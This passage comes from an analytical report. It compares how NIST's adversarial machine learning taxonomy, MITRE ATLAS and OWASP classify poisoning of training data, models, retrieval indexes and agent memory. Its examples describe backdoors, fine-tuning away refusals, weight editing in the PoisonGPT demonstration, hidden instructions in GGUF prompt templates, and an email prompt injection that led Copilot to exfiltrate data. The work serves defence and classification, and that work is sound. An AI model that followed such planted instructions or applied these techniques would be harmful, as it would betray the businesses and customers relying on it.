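Both editions discuss the poisoning of generative models under supply chain because an organisation that uses such a model rarely controls everything that went into it. In E2023, Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with older practice, in which one organisation collected and labelled the data, then trained, validated and deployed the model. In E2025, they list the new dependencies, which include the collection and scoring of data, third-party models, and plugins. Vassilev says that few organisations own all the training data they need, and few can develop their own models.

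The retailer's assistant shows how long the chain can be. A stranger writes a web page, an archive copies it, a laboratory pretrains a model on the archive, another company fine-tunes the model for customer service, and the retailer adapts and deploys the result. Whether the malicious party was the stranger or the fine-tuning company, the retailer receives the damage as part of a model file. For a company at the end of the chain, knowing that the problem came from outside may be more useful than knowing the stage at which it began.

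NIST's generative AI chapter discusses data poisoning mainly in its supply chain section, which fits less well when the poisoner is an insider. The employee who planted false refund answers is not a supplier, and under OWASP's 2025 texts that attack belongs only to the poisoning entry. In the NIST chapter, a reader has to look for it in the supply chain section.

The predictive AI chapter, by contrast, gives poisoning its own section, divided into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. Suppose the same employee also corrupts the data behind the retailer's fraud detector, which is a predictive model. A reader would find that attack in the poisoning section and the attack on the assistant in the supply chain section. The employee did the same thing both times, but the attacks are in different sections because NIST organised the two chapters differently.

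### What the identifiers cover

E2025 was the first edition with an index of numbered attacks. NIST said in its announcement that the index would allow "fine-grain definition and navigation of attacks" and help practitioners communicate consistently. Vassilev gives further purposes, including teaching and building products that check compliance. Other people may therefore write the identifiers into software, contracts and audit forms.

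Every identifier begins with NISTAML, and the first two digits after the point show its heading: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for supply chain. The first four headings are goals an attacker might have. Supply chain is a route by which an attack arrives, so a single attack can match both a goal and the route.

Five identifiers in the generative AI part of the index bear on poisoning:

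| Identifier | Name | Where the generative AI index lists it |
|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.013 | Data Poisoning | Availability, integrity |
| NISTAML.023 | Backdoor Poisoning | Integrity, privacy |
| NISTAML.024 | Targeted Poisoning | Integrity |
| NISTAML.037 | Training Data Attacks | Privacy |
| NISTAML.051 | Model Poisoning | Supply chain |

NISTAML.013 applies equally to a scraped web page, a false instruction example and a dishonest preference comparison. The categories for backdoor and targeted poisoning are more specific, but they describe what the poison does and can apply at any training stage. NISTAML.051 applies to a supplied malicious model whether the attacker pretrained it, fine-tuned it or edited its parameters by hand.

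NIST sometimes gives one technique different identifiers according to the attacker's goal, but never according to the stage of training. In the predictive AI part of the index, for example, model poisoning is NISTAML.011 as an attack on availability, NISTAML.026 as an attack on integrity and NISTAML.051 as a supply chain attack.

The index also doesn't match the chapter. The chapter's supply chain section covers both data poisoning and model poisoning, but the index puts only model poisoning under supply chain. The data poisoning section has no identifier beside its heading. A company that asked a supplier to address everything under NISTAML.05 might think it had included poisoned training data, since the section with that number discusses it at length, but a program working from the index would leave it out.

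NIST attached NISTAML.037 to the paragraph that introduces pretraining and fine-tuning, which makes it the closest thing in the report to an identifier for attacks on the training stages. But the index lists it under privacy as "Training Data Attacks", while the paragraph is about poisoned data and malicious models and doesn't mention privacy. "Training Data Attacks" was already a label in the E2023 diagram, so NIST may have carried over an old category and linked it to the wrong passage. Whatever the cause, NISTAML.037 is a poor choice for citing poisoning by stage.

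The index also has a gap under misuse, where the only generative AI attack it lists is prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues describe a poisoned phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak, and the purpose of a jailbreak is to get round restrictions. But the index lists backdoor poisoning only under integrity and privacy, so this attack would have to go under one of those.

### Fine-tuning circumvention

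E2025 also introduced fine-tuning circumvention, an attack that by definition belongs to one training stage. The attacker changes a model's parameters to remove its refusals or other safety measures its developer built in. The attacker might download an open-weight model, or use a service that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own files. In a simple version, the attacker trains the model on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests until it stops refusing.

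Vassilev and colleagues list this attack under control of the model, together with model poisoning, and their diagram shows it among the attacks that enable misuse. They do not class it as data poisoning, although the attacker's only input may be training examples. As in OWASP's fine-tuning subversion, the attacker runs the training. The attack defeats the developer's restrictions but may not deceive any customer.

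The new category depends on another revision. E2023 had a goal called abuse, which meant repurposing a system for ends such as hate speech or cyberattacks. E2025 replaced it with misuse, which means deliberately getting around technical restrictions set by the system's owner. Removing a model's refusals fits this definition.

Fine-tuning circumvention is the only attack in the E2025 diagram with a training stage in its name, but the index does not list it and it has no identifier. OWASP's fine-tuning subversion is broader because it also includes installing triggers. Under NIST's terms, someone who removes a model's refusals for private use has committed fine-tuning circumvention. If that person also installs a hidden trigger and publishes the model as a safe product, the retailer that downloads it is a victim of model poisoning, and NISTAML.051 applies.

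The current index would handle the retailer's possible troubles as follows:

| What happens | Stage | Attacker's capability | Identifier in E2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer scrapes a poisoned web page | Pretraining | Control of training data | NISTAML.013 |
| An employee plants false answers in support conversations | Fine-tuning | Control of training data | NISTAML.013 |
| A hostile worker submits dishonest comparisons of answers | Preference training | Control of training data | NISTAML.013 |
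| The retailer downloads a model that its supplier has backdoored | Any | Control of the model | NISTAML.051 |
| A customer removes the refusals of a model through a fine-tuning service | Fine-tuning | Control of the model | None |

In the first three rows, NISTAML.023 could replace or accompany the general identifier if the retailer knows that the result is a backdoor, and NISTAML.024 could do so if the retailer knows that it is a targeted failure.

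### The reported error and the 2026 draft

In a note of 3 June 2025 on the web page for Vassilev and colleagues, NIST acknowledged an error in the index on page x and said it would make changes in a future update, but did not describe the error. An earlier correction, on 1 April 2025, concerned the authors' affiliations and the alt text for figures.

Page x, the first page of the index, holds all the predictive AI entries and the generative AI entries for availability, including NISTAML.013. The error could therefore affect the listing of data poisoning. It can't be the odd position of NISTAML.037 or the absence of data poisoning from the generative supply chain list, because both are on the next page.

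NIST (2025) planned to update the report every year, but the next version took nearly 20 months. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released it as an initial public draft under a new number, Special Publication 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. E2025 remains the latest final edition, and the draft may still change.

The draft replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on agentic systems, which plan and carry out actions with tools, and adds an index of attacks on them alongside the general one. It still uses life-cycle stage as a dimension. Neither the abstract nor NIST's announcement mentions separate identifiers for pretraining and fine-tuning. A revised index would have been a natural place to introduce them, so the omission is weak evidence that NIST has kept its existing approach.

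### Should the identifiers include the stage?

A large practical advantage of leaving out the stage is that people can use the identifiers without knowing when the model was poisoned. If staff at the retailer discover that an odd phrase makes the assistant approve any refund, they can record NISTAML.023 the same day. If each stage had its own identifier, they would have to guess, because tracing the backdoor to a web page, an instruction example or a set of dishonest comparisons could take months, and may be impossible if the model's developer won't share its training data.

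Identifiers that don't specify a training stage should also last longer. E2023 describes two distinct stages, while E2025 describes a four-step pipeline, and developers have since blurred the steps further by mixing instruction examples into the end of pretraining. If NIST had given data, backdoor and targeted poisoning a separate identifier for each InstructGPT step, it would have needed 12 identifiers, plus three more for each new step. The single definition of data poisoning still applies because the attacker's basic capability, control of some training data, is the same throughout.

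This is a problem for people who have to act on an identifier. The retailer's security team can't determine what to repair from NISTAML.013, just as it can't from OWASP's LLM05:2026. Compliance products make the problem worse, because a vendor whose tool inspects fine-tuning files could truthfully state that it addresses NISTAML.013, and a buyer could reasonably take this to include pretraining. Reading the report would correct the misunderstanding, but identifiers are meant to save people from rereading the text each time.

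These drawbacks seem real, but they don't seem to justify adding more identifiers. NIST could keep the present ones and let users add the stage as a separate label, as in "NISTAML.013, instruction tuning". Three poisoning identifiers and four stage labels would cover all 12 combinations, and a team that did not know the stage could leave the label out. This would be consistent with the report, which already treats stage as a separate dimension.

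In E2025's section on direct prompting attacks, in which a user tries to manipulate a model through its input, Vassilev and colleagues sort defences by numbered steps in the model's life cycle. Pretraining is step 2, post-training (which includes fine-tuning) is step 3, evaluation is step 4 and deployment is step 5. They don't use these numbers in the section on poisoning.

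## How does MITRE ATLAS classify the poisoning of training data and models?

ATLAS has one technique for poisoned training data, whether the victim uses the data for pretraining or fine-tuning. It separates other parts of a poisoning attack, such as publishing a poisoned dataset, getting it into a victim's system and altering a finished model. ATLAS separates these steps by what the attacker is trying to achieve, not by the stage of training.

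### Tactics, techniques and case studies

ATLAS describes an attack as a series of steps, each with a tactic (the attacker's aim) and a technique (the means). Suppose an attacker uploads a backdoored customer-service model to Hugging Face and a retailer installs it. The upload belongs to Resource Development, the tactic of building or obtaining what an attack needs. The installation belongs to Initial Access, the tactic of gaining a first foothold in the target's system.

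MITRE lists 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, from using a public chatbot to holding a full copy of its parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model, for example by poisoning it or by training a substitute to practise on. Some techniques have sub-techniques, which carry an extra number, so AML.T0018.002 is a sub-technique of AML.T0018.

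Case studies supply the evidence. MITRE labels each one as an incident or an exercise (usually a demonstration by researchers) and assigns a technique and a tactic to each of its steps.

The catalogue dates from October 2020 and has grown quickly. A year later, MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques and 15 case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, released in September 2025, and the data file for July 2026 contains 101 techniques. The creation dates in that file are not always accurate. It dates a technique for acquiring web domains to March 2025, but MITRE (2024) announced the technique in September 2024.

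### The techniques for poisoned data and models

These are the main techniques in the July 2026 file that bear on poisoned training data and models:

| Technique | Tactic | Maturity | Created |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | Realized | May 2021 |
| AML.T0115 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Resource Development | Realized | July 2026 |
| AML.T0115.000 Datasets | Resource Development | Demonstrated | July 2026 |
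| AML.T0115.001 Models | Resource Development | Realized | July 2026 |
| AML.T0010 AI Supply Chain Compromise | Initial Access | Realized | May 2021 |
| AML.T0010.002 Data | Initial Access | Realized | May 2021 |
| AML.T0010.003 Model | Initial Access | Realized | May 2021 |
| AML.T0018 Manipulate AI Model | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Realized | May 2021 |
| AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated | May 2021 |
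| AML.T0018.001 Modify AI Model Architecture | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated | May 2021 |
| AML.T0018.002 Embed Malware | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Realized | April 2025 |
| AML.T0018.003 Modify Prompt Construction Logic | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated | July 2026 |

MITRE defines Training Data Poisoning as manipulating the data used to train or fine-tune a model to influence its behaviour. The attacker can add, remove or change examples, alter labels, or interfere with feedback or data collection. Because it includes feedback, the technique also covers dishonest comparisons of answers in preference training.

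Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts covers making and distributing a poisoned dataset, model or agent tool, before any victim is involved. AI Supply Chain Compromise covers how such a component gets into a victim's system. Its Data sub-technique includes public datasets and outside labelling services, where an attacker can change the labels on a company's private data. Its Model sub-technique covers downloaded models, which victims most commonly use as a base for fine-tuning.

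Manipulate AI Model covers changes to the model or the files packaged with it. An attacker may change the weights, add or remove layers, or attach a second network that detects a trigger. Embed Malware covers the malicious pickle files that OWASP includes in its poisoning entry and NIST leaves out.

The newest sub-technique, Modify Prompt Construction Logic, covers attacks that alter a model file without changing its weights. Some formats, such as GGUF, package the weights with a template that assembles the text sent to the model. An attacker could edit the template so that every question reaches the retailer's assistant with a hidden instruction to recommend a certain brand. Retraining the model would not remove the instruction, and a scanner that looks for malicious code could miss it because the software is using the template as intended. This attack doesn't fit the categories of pretraining,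 fine-tuning or embedding poisoning.

On 31 July 2026 MITRE reorganised several of these techniques. AML.T0020, previously called Poison Training Data, is now only under Persistence. PromptRiskDB, a third-party database with a copy of the older version, lists it under both Persistence and Resource Development.

ATLAS used to have separate techniques for publishing poisoned datasets (AML.T0019, described in MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*) and poisoned models (AML.T0058, described in MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models*). Neither number is in the July file, and the new AML.T0115 covers the same actions. The ratings did not change, since PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* lists Demonstrated and PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Models* lists Realized, as in the table. A security team whose records cite AML.T0019 or AML.T0058 will have to look up the replacement, but references to AML.T0020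 still work even though that technique was renamed.

### Do the definitions separate pretraining from fine-tuning?

None of these definitions treats pretraining and fine-tuning as separate targets. Training Data Poisoning and the sub-technique for published datasets both cover "training or fine-tuning". The older definition in MITRE's *Poison Training Data* refers only to datasets used by a model and doesn't specify a stage. MITRE therefore seems to have added fine-tuning to clarify that the existing technique includes it, not to prepare for separate pretraining and fine-tuning techniques.

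Fine-tuning appears in two other definitions. In Poison AI Model, it is one of several ways to tamper with a model, along with editing weights directly and training on poisoned data. In the supply chain sub-technique for models, the victim fine-tunes a model after downloading it.

ATLAS does not list embedding as a separate stage. If an attacker poisons the text pairs used to train an embedding model, AML.T0020 (Poison Training Data) applies, because an embedding model is also an AI model. A forged document in a retrieval index falls under a separate technique, RAG Poisoning.

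Poison AI Model and Training Data Poisoning overlap because both can involve training on bad data. The most natural way to tell them apart, as with OWASP's fine-tuning subversion, is by whether the victim trains the model (Training Data Poisoning) or the attacker does (Poison AI Model). The definitions don't include this rule, and an analyst could reasonably record both techniques when an attacker fine-tunes a model on false answers and then gives it to the retailer.

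An attacker may also fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention and gives it no identifier. MITRE mentions it under AML.T0016.002, a sub-technique for obtaining generative AI, where the altered model is a tool an attacker might use against someone else, for example to write phishing messages. MITRE's definition of Poison AI Model is broad enough to cover this fine-tuning too.

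### What the tactics record instead

The tactics describe how far the attacker has got. Under Resource Development, the attacker is still working outside the retailer's systems, and the retailer may be unable to see it. Under Initial Access, the poisoned component is entering the retailer's system, so the retailer can inspect it. Under Persistence, the attacker has a lasting influence. MITRE explains that behaviour learned from poisoned data may remain after the data is no longer accessible, just as an intruder in a conventional network may keep access after a password changes.

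The definitions would classify the retailer's possible troubles like this:

| What happens | Stage | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer scrapes a poisoned web page | Pretraining | AML.T0115.000, AML.T0010.002, AML.T0020 |
| The retailer fine-tunes on a poisoned public dataset | Fine-tuning | AML.T0115.000, AML.T0010.002, AML.T0020 |
| An employee plants false answers in support conversations | Fine-tuning | AML.T0020 |
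| A worker at a labelling company submits dishonest comparisons | Preference training | AML.T0010.002, AML.T0020 |
| The retailer downloads a model whose weights an attacker has changed | After pretraining | AML.T0018.000, AML.T0115.001, AML.T0010.003 |

ATLAS assigns the same three techniques to the poisoned web page and the poisoned public dataset, although they affect different stages. The dishonest employee affects fine-tuning, as the public dataset does, but ATLAS assigns this attack different techniques because the employee already had access to the training data and did not need to publish anything or go through a supplier.

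The ATLAS classification helps a company see where it could have stopped an attack. For the public dataset, the retailer could have checked the source before downloading it. That check would not have caught the employee, so the retailer would need to review who can edit its support conversations. But the ATLAS techniques alone, like the OWASP and NIST identifiers, don't show which model needs repair.

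Two techniques from March 2026 cover attackers who try to win trust before distributing anything harmful. In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull, the attacker publishes a sound model or dataset, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. In AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation, the attacker builds up downloads, favourable ratings and a credible history. MITRE places both under Defense Evasion, because buyers often examine a component more carefully when they first choose it than when they update it.

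The tags don't always describe an attack's progress accurately. One case study covers a demonstration of split-view poisoning (buying domains on a dataset's list of web addresses) against ten web-scale datasets. MITRE assigns creating the poisoned data to Persistence and the next step, putting it on the purchased domains, to Resource Development. Taken literally, this means the attacker has a lasting foothold before anyone has downloaded anything. This is probably because the July change removed AML.T0020 from Resource Development, where creating the data would fit better.

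### PoisonGPT, step by step

PoisonGPT, the demonstration by Mithril Security that OWASP cites, is a good test of the scheme because the researchers did not poison any training data. MITRE dates the exercise to July 2023 and divides it into seven steps:

| Step | What happened or could have happened | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers downloaded GPT-J-6B, an open model | AML.T0002.001 Models (a form of Acquire Public AI Artifacts) | Resource Development |
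| 2 | They edited its weights to insert a false fact | AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model | AI Attack Staging |
| 3 | They compared the altered model with the original | AML.T0042 Verify Attack | AI Attack Staging |
| 4 | They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a similar name | AML.T0115.001 Models (a form of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts) | Resource Development |
| 5 | Users could have downloaded it and built it into applications | AML.T0010.003 Model | Initial Access |
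| 6 | Users could have lost trust in those applications | AML.T0031 Erode AI Model Integrity | Impact |
| 7 | They could also have lost trust in the original model's creators | AML.T0048.001 Reputational Harm | Impact |

The false fact was that Yuri Gagarin had been the first man to land on the moon. To insert it, the researchers used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a chosen association without retraining the model. A layer in the model multiplies an input vector *k* by a matrix of weights *W*. ROME replaces that matrix with

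$$W' = W + uv^{\top}$$

where *u* and *v* are vectors. The layer's output changes by *u* multiplied by *v* · *k*, the dot product of *v* and the input. If *v* is (1, 0), an input of (0, 2) gives a dot product of 0, so the output stays the same. An input of (3, 0) gives 3, so the output moves by 3*u*. The person editing the model chooses *v* to respond strongly to the subject of the false fact and only weakly to other subjects, and chooses *u* to push the answer towards the false one.

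For the third step, the researchers ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. MITRE takes this as a sign that the tampering would be hard to detect. The result is good evidence that the edit did little damage elsewhere, but a test of toxic language was unlikely to reveal a false claim about the moon landings, which a buyer would have found at once by asking about Gagarin.

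The researchers uploaded to a repository whose name left out one letter of the original. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers disclosed the exercise. The last three steps describe what might have happened to users, not recorded harm.

AML.T0020 is correctly absent from the list because the researchers changed the weights directly. If they had planted the same falsehood in web pages before GPT-J-6B's developer collected its training data, AML.T0020 would have applied instead of Poison AI Model. ATLAS can therefore distinguish tampering with data from tampering with a model, even when both produce the same wrong answer.

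The case also shows that attacks don't always follow the order in which ATLAS lists its tactics. Initial Access is third on the list and AI Attack Staging is thirteenth, but here the staging came first, because an attacker who supplies a model can finish poisoning it before having a victim.

### How strong is the evidence for each technique?

The maturity rating, which MITRE added in version 5.0.0, shows the level of evidence that a technique works. According to MITRE, Feasible means the technique has worked in research, Demonstrated means it has worked in a trial attack or demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The rating doesn't measure how often an attack happens or how much damage it does.

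MITRE rates Training Data Poisoning as Realized, and at least two recorded incidents support this. In March 2016, users of the forum 4chan sent many racist and offensive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Tay began to produce similar language, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In 2020, someone uploaded altered copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a site for sharing suspicious files. Several security vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run.

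Neither incident involved pretraining or fine-tuning data for a modern language model. Tay learned from users while it was running, and the VirusTotal files affected malware classifiers. The split-view case is much closer to pretraining a foundation model, but it is an exercise. The Realized rating therefore doesn't show that anyone has maliciously poisoned a foundation model's pretraining data. If MITRE rated each stage separately, these three cases would support only a rating of Demonstrated for pretraining.

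The ratings for model tampering need similar care. ATLAS rates Manipulate AI Model as Realized, but only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, has that rating. Poison AI Model, the sub-technique that covers altered weights, is rated Demonstrated. The parent technique's rating may therefore be based on evidence of malicious code in model files, rather than evidence that criminals already distribute models with altered weights.

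The same distinction probably explains why publishing poisoned models is Realized but poisoning a model's weights is not. MITRE counts a model as poisoned for this purpose if it contains malicious code, so an attacker can publish one without changing any weights.

When ATLAS lists a technique under a real incident, the attackers may not have used it. In the ShadowRay incident, attackers broke into exposed computing clusters that organisations used for AI work. MITRE tags one step as a supply chain compromise through a model, but writes only that stolen Hugging Face credentials "could allow" the attackers to replace the victims' models.

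### Life-cycle phases

ATLAS also has labels for stages of development, but MITRE attaches them to mitigations (the measures it recommends against attacks), not to techniques. The six stages are Business and Data Understanding, Data Preparation, AI Model Engineering, AI Model Evaluation, Deployment, and Monitoring and Maintenance. MITRE labels techniques by whether they apply to predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or an organisation's ordinary computer systems.

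None of the six phases separates pretraining from fine-tuning, because both involve Data Preparation and AI Model Engineering. A laboratory goes through these two phases when it trains a foundation model on web text, and the retailer goes through them again when it fine-tunes that model on support conversations. The description of the mitigation Generative AI Model Alignment mentions instruction tuning and training on human feedback, but its labels are the broader phases AI Model Engineering, AI Model Evaluation and Deployment.

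The labels are therefore less specific than NIST's numbered steps for defences against direct prompting, which separate pretraining from post-training. Filtering ATLAS's mitigations by Data Preparation gives the same list for a web-scale pretraining dataset as for a few thousand support conversations.

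## Is poisoned retrieval data counted as poisoning, injection or something else?

The three frameworks classify poisoned retrieval data differently. NIST treats a malicious document in a RAG index as indirect prompt injection, which reaches the model through outside material instead of the user's message. MITRE lists the attack as RAG Poisoning, and a separate injection technique also applies if the document contains instructions. OWASP added an entry for vectors and embeddings in its 2025 edition, but it also describes the attack under prompt injection, and its 2026 poisoning entry also covers retrieval.

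Two documents from the retailer's index show the differences. The forged notice about refund deadlines only gives a false date, while the planted product review contains instructions for the assistant to send customers to a fraudulent payment page.

| Framework | Forged notice with a false date | Review with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2023 | No clear place | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
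| OWASP, 2025 edition | LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08:2025 and LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection |
| OWASP, 2026 edition | LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning, LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The same two, plus LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection |
| NIST, E2025 | NISTAML.015 Indirect Prompt Injection | NISTAML.015 Indirect Prompt Injection |
| ATLAS, July 2026 | AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | AML.T0070 and AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection |

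### NIST and resource control

Vassilev and colleagues classify tampering with a RAG system's documents as a deployment attack that requires resource control, meaning the ability to change outside material that the model reads.

According to NIST, many attacks on deployed language models work because the models receive data and instructions through the same channel. NIST compares this to SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. In a retailer's AI assistant, the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as one stretch of text. The model may therefore follow an instruction in a product review as if the retailer had written it.

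This explains the malicious review well but the forged notice less well. The notice contains no instructions, and the assistant reports what the document says, as the retailer wants. The notice still belongs under indirect prompt injection because the attacker needed resource control to plant it. But someone at the retailer who looked up "data poisoning" in NIST's index would find NISTAML.013, which is about training data.

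NIST's approach has the advantage of covering attacks with different purposes under one identifier. The index lists NISTAML.015 under availability, integrity and privacy, so it applies whether a planted document makes the assistant fail, give false answers or reveal a customer's details.

### One email in ATLAS

MITRE divides the attack into steps, so it doesn't have to choose between poisoning and injection. One of its case studies covers a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's emails and files. The study has 12 steps, and these five show how the malicious text moved through the system:

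| Step | What happened | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The researchers hid instructions in a business-like email that a later search was likely to find | AML.T0066 Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development |
| 4 | They sent it to a user's inbox | AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial Access |
| 6 | The system automatically added the email to a RAG database | AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | Persistence |
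| 7 | The user later invoked Copilot, which retrieved the email | AML.T0051.002 Triggered (a form of LLM Prompt Injection) | Execution |
| 8 | The instructions made Copilot collect sensitive business information | AML.T0085.000 RAG Databases | Collection |

Copilot then displayed an image whose web address contained the stolen information in encoded form. The user's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the information to the researchers without the user clicking anything.

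MITRE therefore counts the same email as poisoning when it enters the database and as injection when the model reads it. If the user had never asked a question that retrieved the email, the poisoning would have happened without the injection. The forged refund notice would not involve injection even after a customer asked about refunds.

### What OWASP means by "embedding"

OWASP's 2025 list includes an entry called Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. The poisoning entry had listed embedding since 2023, but the wording suggests that it had not covered retrieval.

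The title, definition and first example in OWASP's 2023 entry all concern training, and a company that indexes its returns policy isn't training anything.

OWASP says attacks on fine-tuning and embedding data are the most common case, which is some evidence for the other reading. Few companies that build applications train an embedding model, but many convert their own documents into vectors for search, so OWASP may well have had RAG in mind, even though its definition doesn't cover it.

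The shorter definition in the 2025 poisoning entry fits indexing as well as training, but the rest of the entry is still written as if poisoning happens during training. For example, OWASP calls poisoning an integrity attack because tampering with training data makes a model's predictions less accurate.

One of the entry's recommended measures also makes little sense if "embedding" means indexing. OWASP advises developers to store information from users in a vector database so that they can adjust it without retraining the model. This is a reasonable way to keep bad data out of a model's parameters, but it puts untrusted text directly into indexing, which under that definition is one of the stages an attacker can poison.

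OWASP created the Vector and Embedding Weaknesses entry for RAG, so "embedding" clearly has the search sense there. Besides poisoning, the entry covers inversion attacks, which reconstruct the original text from its vectors, and leaks between customers who share a vector database. As an example of poisoning, it describes a job applicant who hides white text on a white background in a résumé, telling the screening system to recommend them.

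That example is also a prompt injection. Under Prompt Injection in the same edition, OWASP describes an attacker who changes a document in a RAG repository so that instructions in it produce misleading answers. The two attacks work in almost the same way, but OWASP calls one data poisoning and the other injection. A security team could defend either label, so two teams at the same company might file the malicious review differently without noticing that they had the same problem.

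The 2026 poisoning entry names retrieval separately, so "embedding" no longer has to cover every step between a document and an answer. The poisoning entry still overlaps with the vector entry, now LLM09:2026.

### Agent memory and tool data

Besides an index, an agent may find planted text in its memory of earlier conversations or in other systems that it searches with tools.

MITRE covers memory under AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), which has two sub-techniques. Memory (AML.T0080.000) applies when an attacker changes what an assistant remembers from one session to the next. The assistant itself may write the malicious entry. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to remember that the customer prefers a certain brand. If the assistant saves this, it may recommend that brand for months, even if the customer never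 visits the page again.

The other sub-technique, Thread (AML.T0080.001), covers malicious instructions that stay in a single conversation. A conversation can last a long time and involve several people. In MITRE's example of an agent in a Slack channel, one participant's message can affect how the agent later responds to everyone else.

MITRE's AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) applies when an agent's tool works properly but returns data that someone has tampered with. If the tool itself is malicious and alters its results, the technique is AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110). If the agent reads a page on the attacker's own website, the technique may be Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078).

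Tool data poisoning overlaps with RAG poisoning because MITRE includes knowledge bases and search indexes among the sources it affects. If the retailer's agent searches its index through a tool, the forged notice fits both techniques. MITRE rates RAG poisoning as Demonstrated but tool data poisoning only as Feasible, so the evidence for the same attack looks stronger or weaker depending on which technique an analyst chooses.

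OWASP covers memory in a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, published in December 2025. Its sixth entry, Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06), covers malicious or misleading content in information that an agent keeps, retrieves or reuses, including RAG stores. The entry groups retrieval with memory instead of training, which seems sensible because both change what the model reads but not its parameters. Its title also does not use the word "embedding". But OWASP's two lists overlap, so if an agent reads the malicious review, four identifiers could apply: LLM01:2026, LLM05:2026, LLM09:2026 and ASI06.

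NIST's E2025 index has no identifier for agent memory. Indirect prompt injection would cover the web page that planted the false preference, but the index has no separate name for the entry that remains in memory afterwards.

### The argument for a separate entry

The main argument for separating retrieval poisoning from training data poisoning is that the model's parameters don't change. If the retailer deletes the forged notice, the next customer gets the right deadline. The attack also works at inference, when the model is answering questions, so an attacker can target an assistant already in use without waiting for anyone to train a new model.

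The forged notice also affects only the answers to questions that retrieve it. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, it scored 0.99 against a question about refund deadlines and ranked first. Suppose another customer asks about opening hours, and the question's vector is (0, 1). The opening hours page scores 1, the returns policy 0.80 and the forged notice 0.69. The notice ranks last, so an assistant that passes only the best match to the model leaves it out. A falsehood that a model learned in training can affect an answer without being retrieved.

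Deleting a false document isn't always simple. In a technique MITRE calls False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071), the attacker hides a false document inside an ordinary one. For example, part of a long product description might imitate the start of a new search result, with its own title, author and date. The index contains one entry, but the model treats it as two documents. Staff who search the index for the false document won't find an entry with its title, so they have to work out which genuine-looking entry contains it. Tools that monitor the data may not detect it either.

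A bigger weakness is that most of these arguments also apply to prompt injection. A hostile message that a customer types into the chat also leaves the parameters unchanged and works at inference. The arguments show that retrieval poisoning differs from training data poisoning, but not that it needs its own entry rather than a place under injection, where NIST puts it. The better reason to separate it from ordinary injection is that the poisoned document stays in the index and can affect every customer who asks a similar question.

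### The argument for one family

Retrieval poisoning can be grouped with training data poisoning because both attacks persist. An attacker puts false or malicious content into stored data, and the system later produces bad output, often for someone who has never dealt with the attacker.

The attacker may not know which kind of attack they are carrying out. A false web page about the retailer could end up in a pretraining dataset, an assistant's web search results, or both. In each case, the retailer faces a similar decision about whose text to trust and who may edit it. Grouping these attacks in a single family encourages a company to consider this for all its stored data, including sources it doesn't think of as training data.

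The cost is the same as with OWASP's and NIST's broad identifiers, which don't tell anyone what to repair.

MITRE ATLAS groups training data poisoning, RAG poisoning, agent context poisoning and tool data poisoning under the Persistence tactic, but lists each as a separate technique. OWASP's Top 10 has only one level, so OWASP has to choose between a broad entry and several narrow ones. In 2026 it kept one broad entry and one narrow one, which is probably why they overlap.

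### A poisoned embedding model

Suppose the retailer downloads an embedding model that an attacker trained to match questions about refunds with the page on opening hours. Customers who ask about refunds will get useless answers, even though every document in the index is genuine and the language model works properly.

The arguments for a separate retrieval entry mostly fail in this case, although it looks like a retrieval problem. The attacker did the damage during training, which changed the embedding model's parameters but not the language model's. The damage appears only when somebody searches, but deleting documents wouldn't help because none of them is false.

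Under NIST's definitions, this case is model poisoning (NISTAML.051), because the retailer received a malicious model. In ATLAS it fits Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), whose definition is broad enough to include embedding models, although MITRE doesn't mention them in it. RAG Poisoning doesn't apply because nobody added malicious content to the indexed data. In OWASP's 2025 edition, the case could plausibly fall under three entries: the poisoning entry, which mentions embedding data; the vector entry, whose title fits; and Supply Chain, because the model came from outside.

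The one-family approach easily includes the case, but staff would still have to find out what went wrong. They could first read the documents that the search returns. If these are genuine but irrelevant, staff could recompute the stored vectors with the same embedding model. Different results would suggest that someone had altered the database or that the vectors were out of date. If the vectors match, staff could try another embedding model, and a much better ranking would point to a fault in the original one. That fault could be accidental, so it wouldn't prove an attack.

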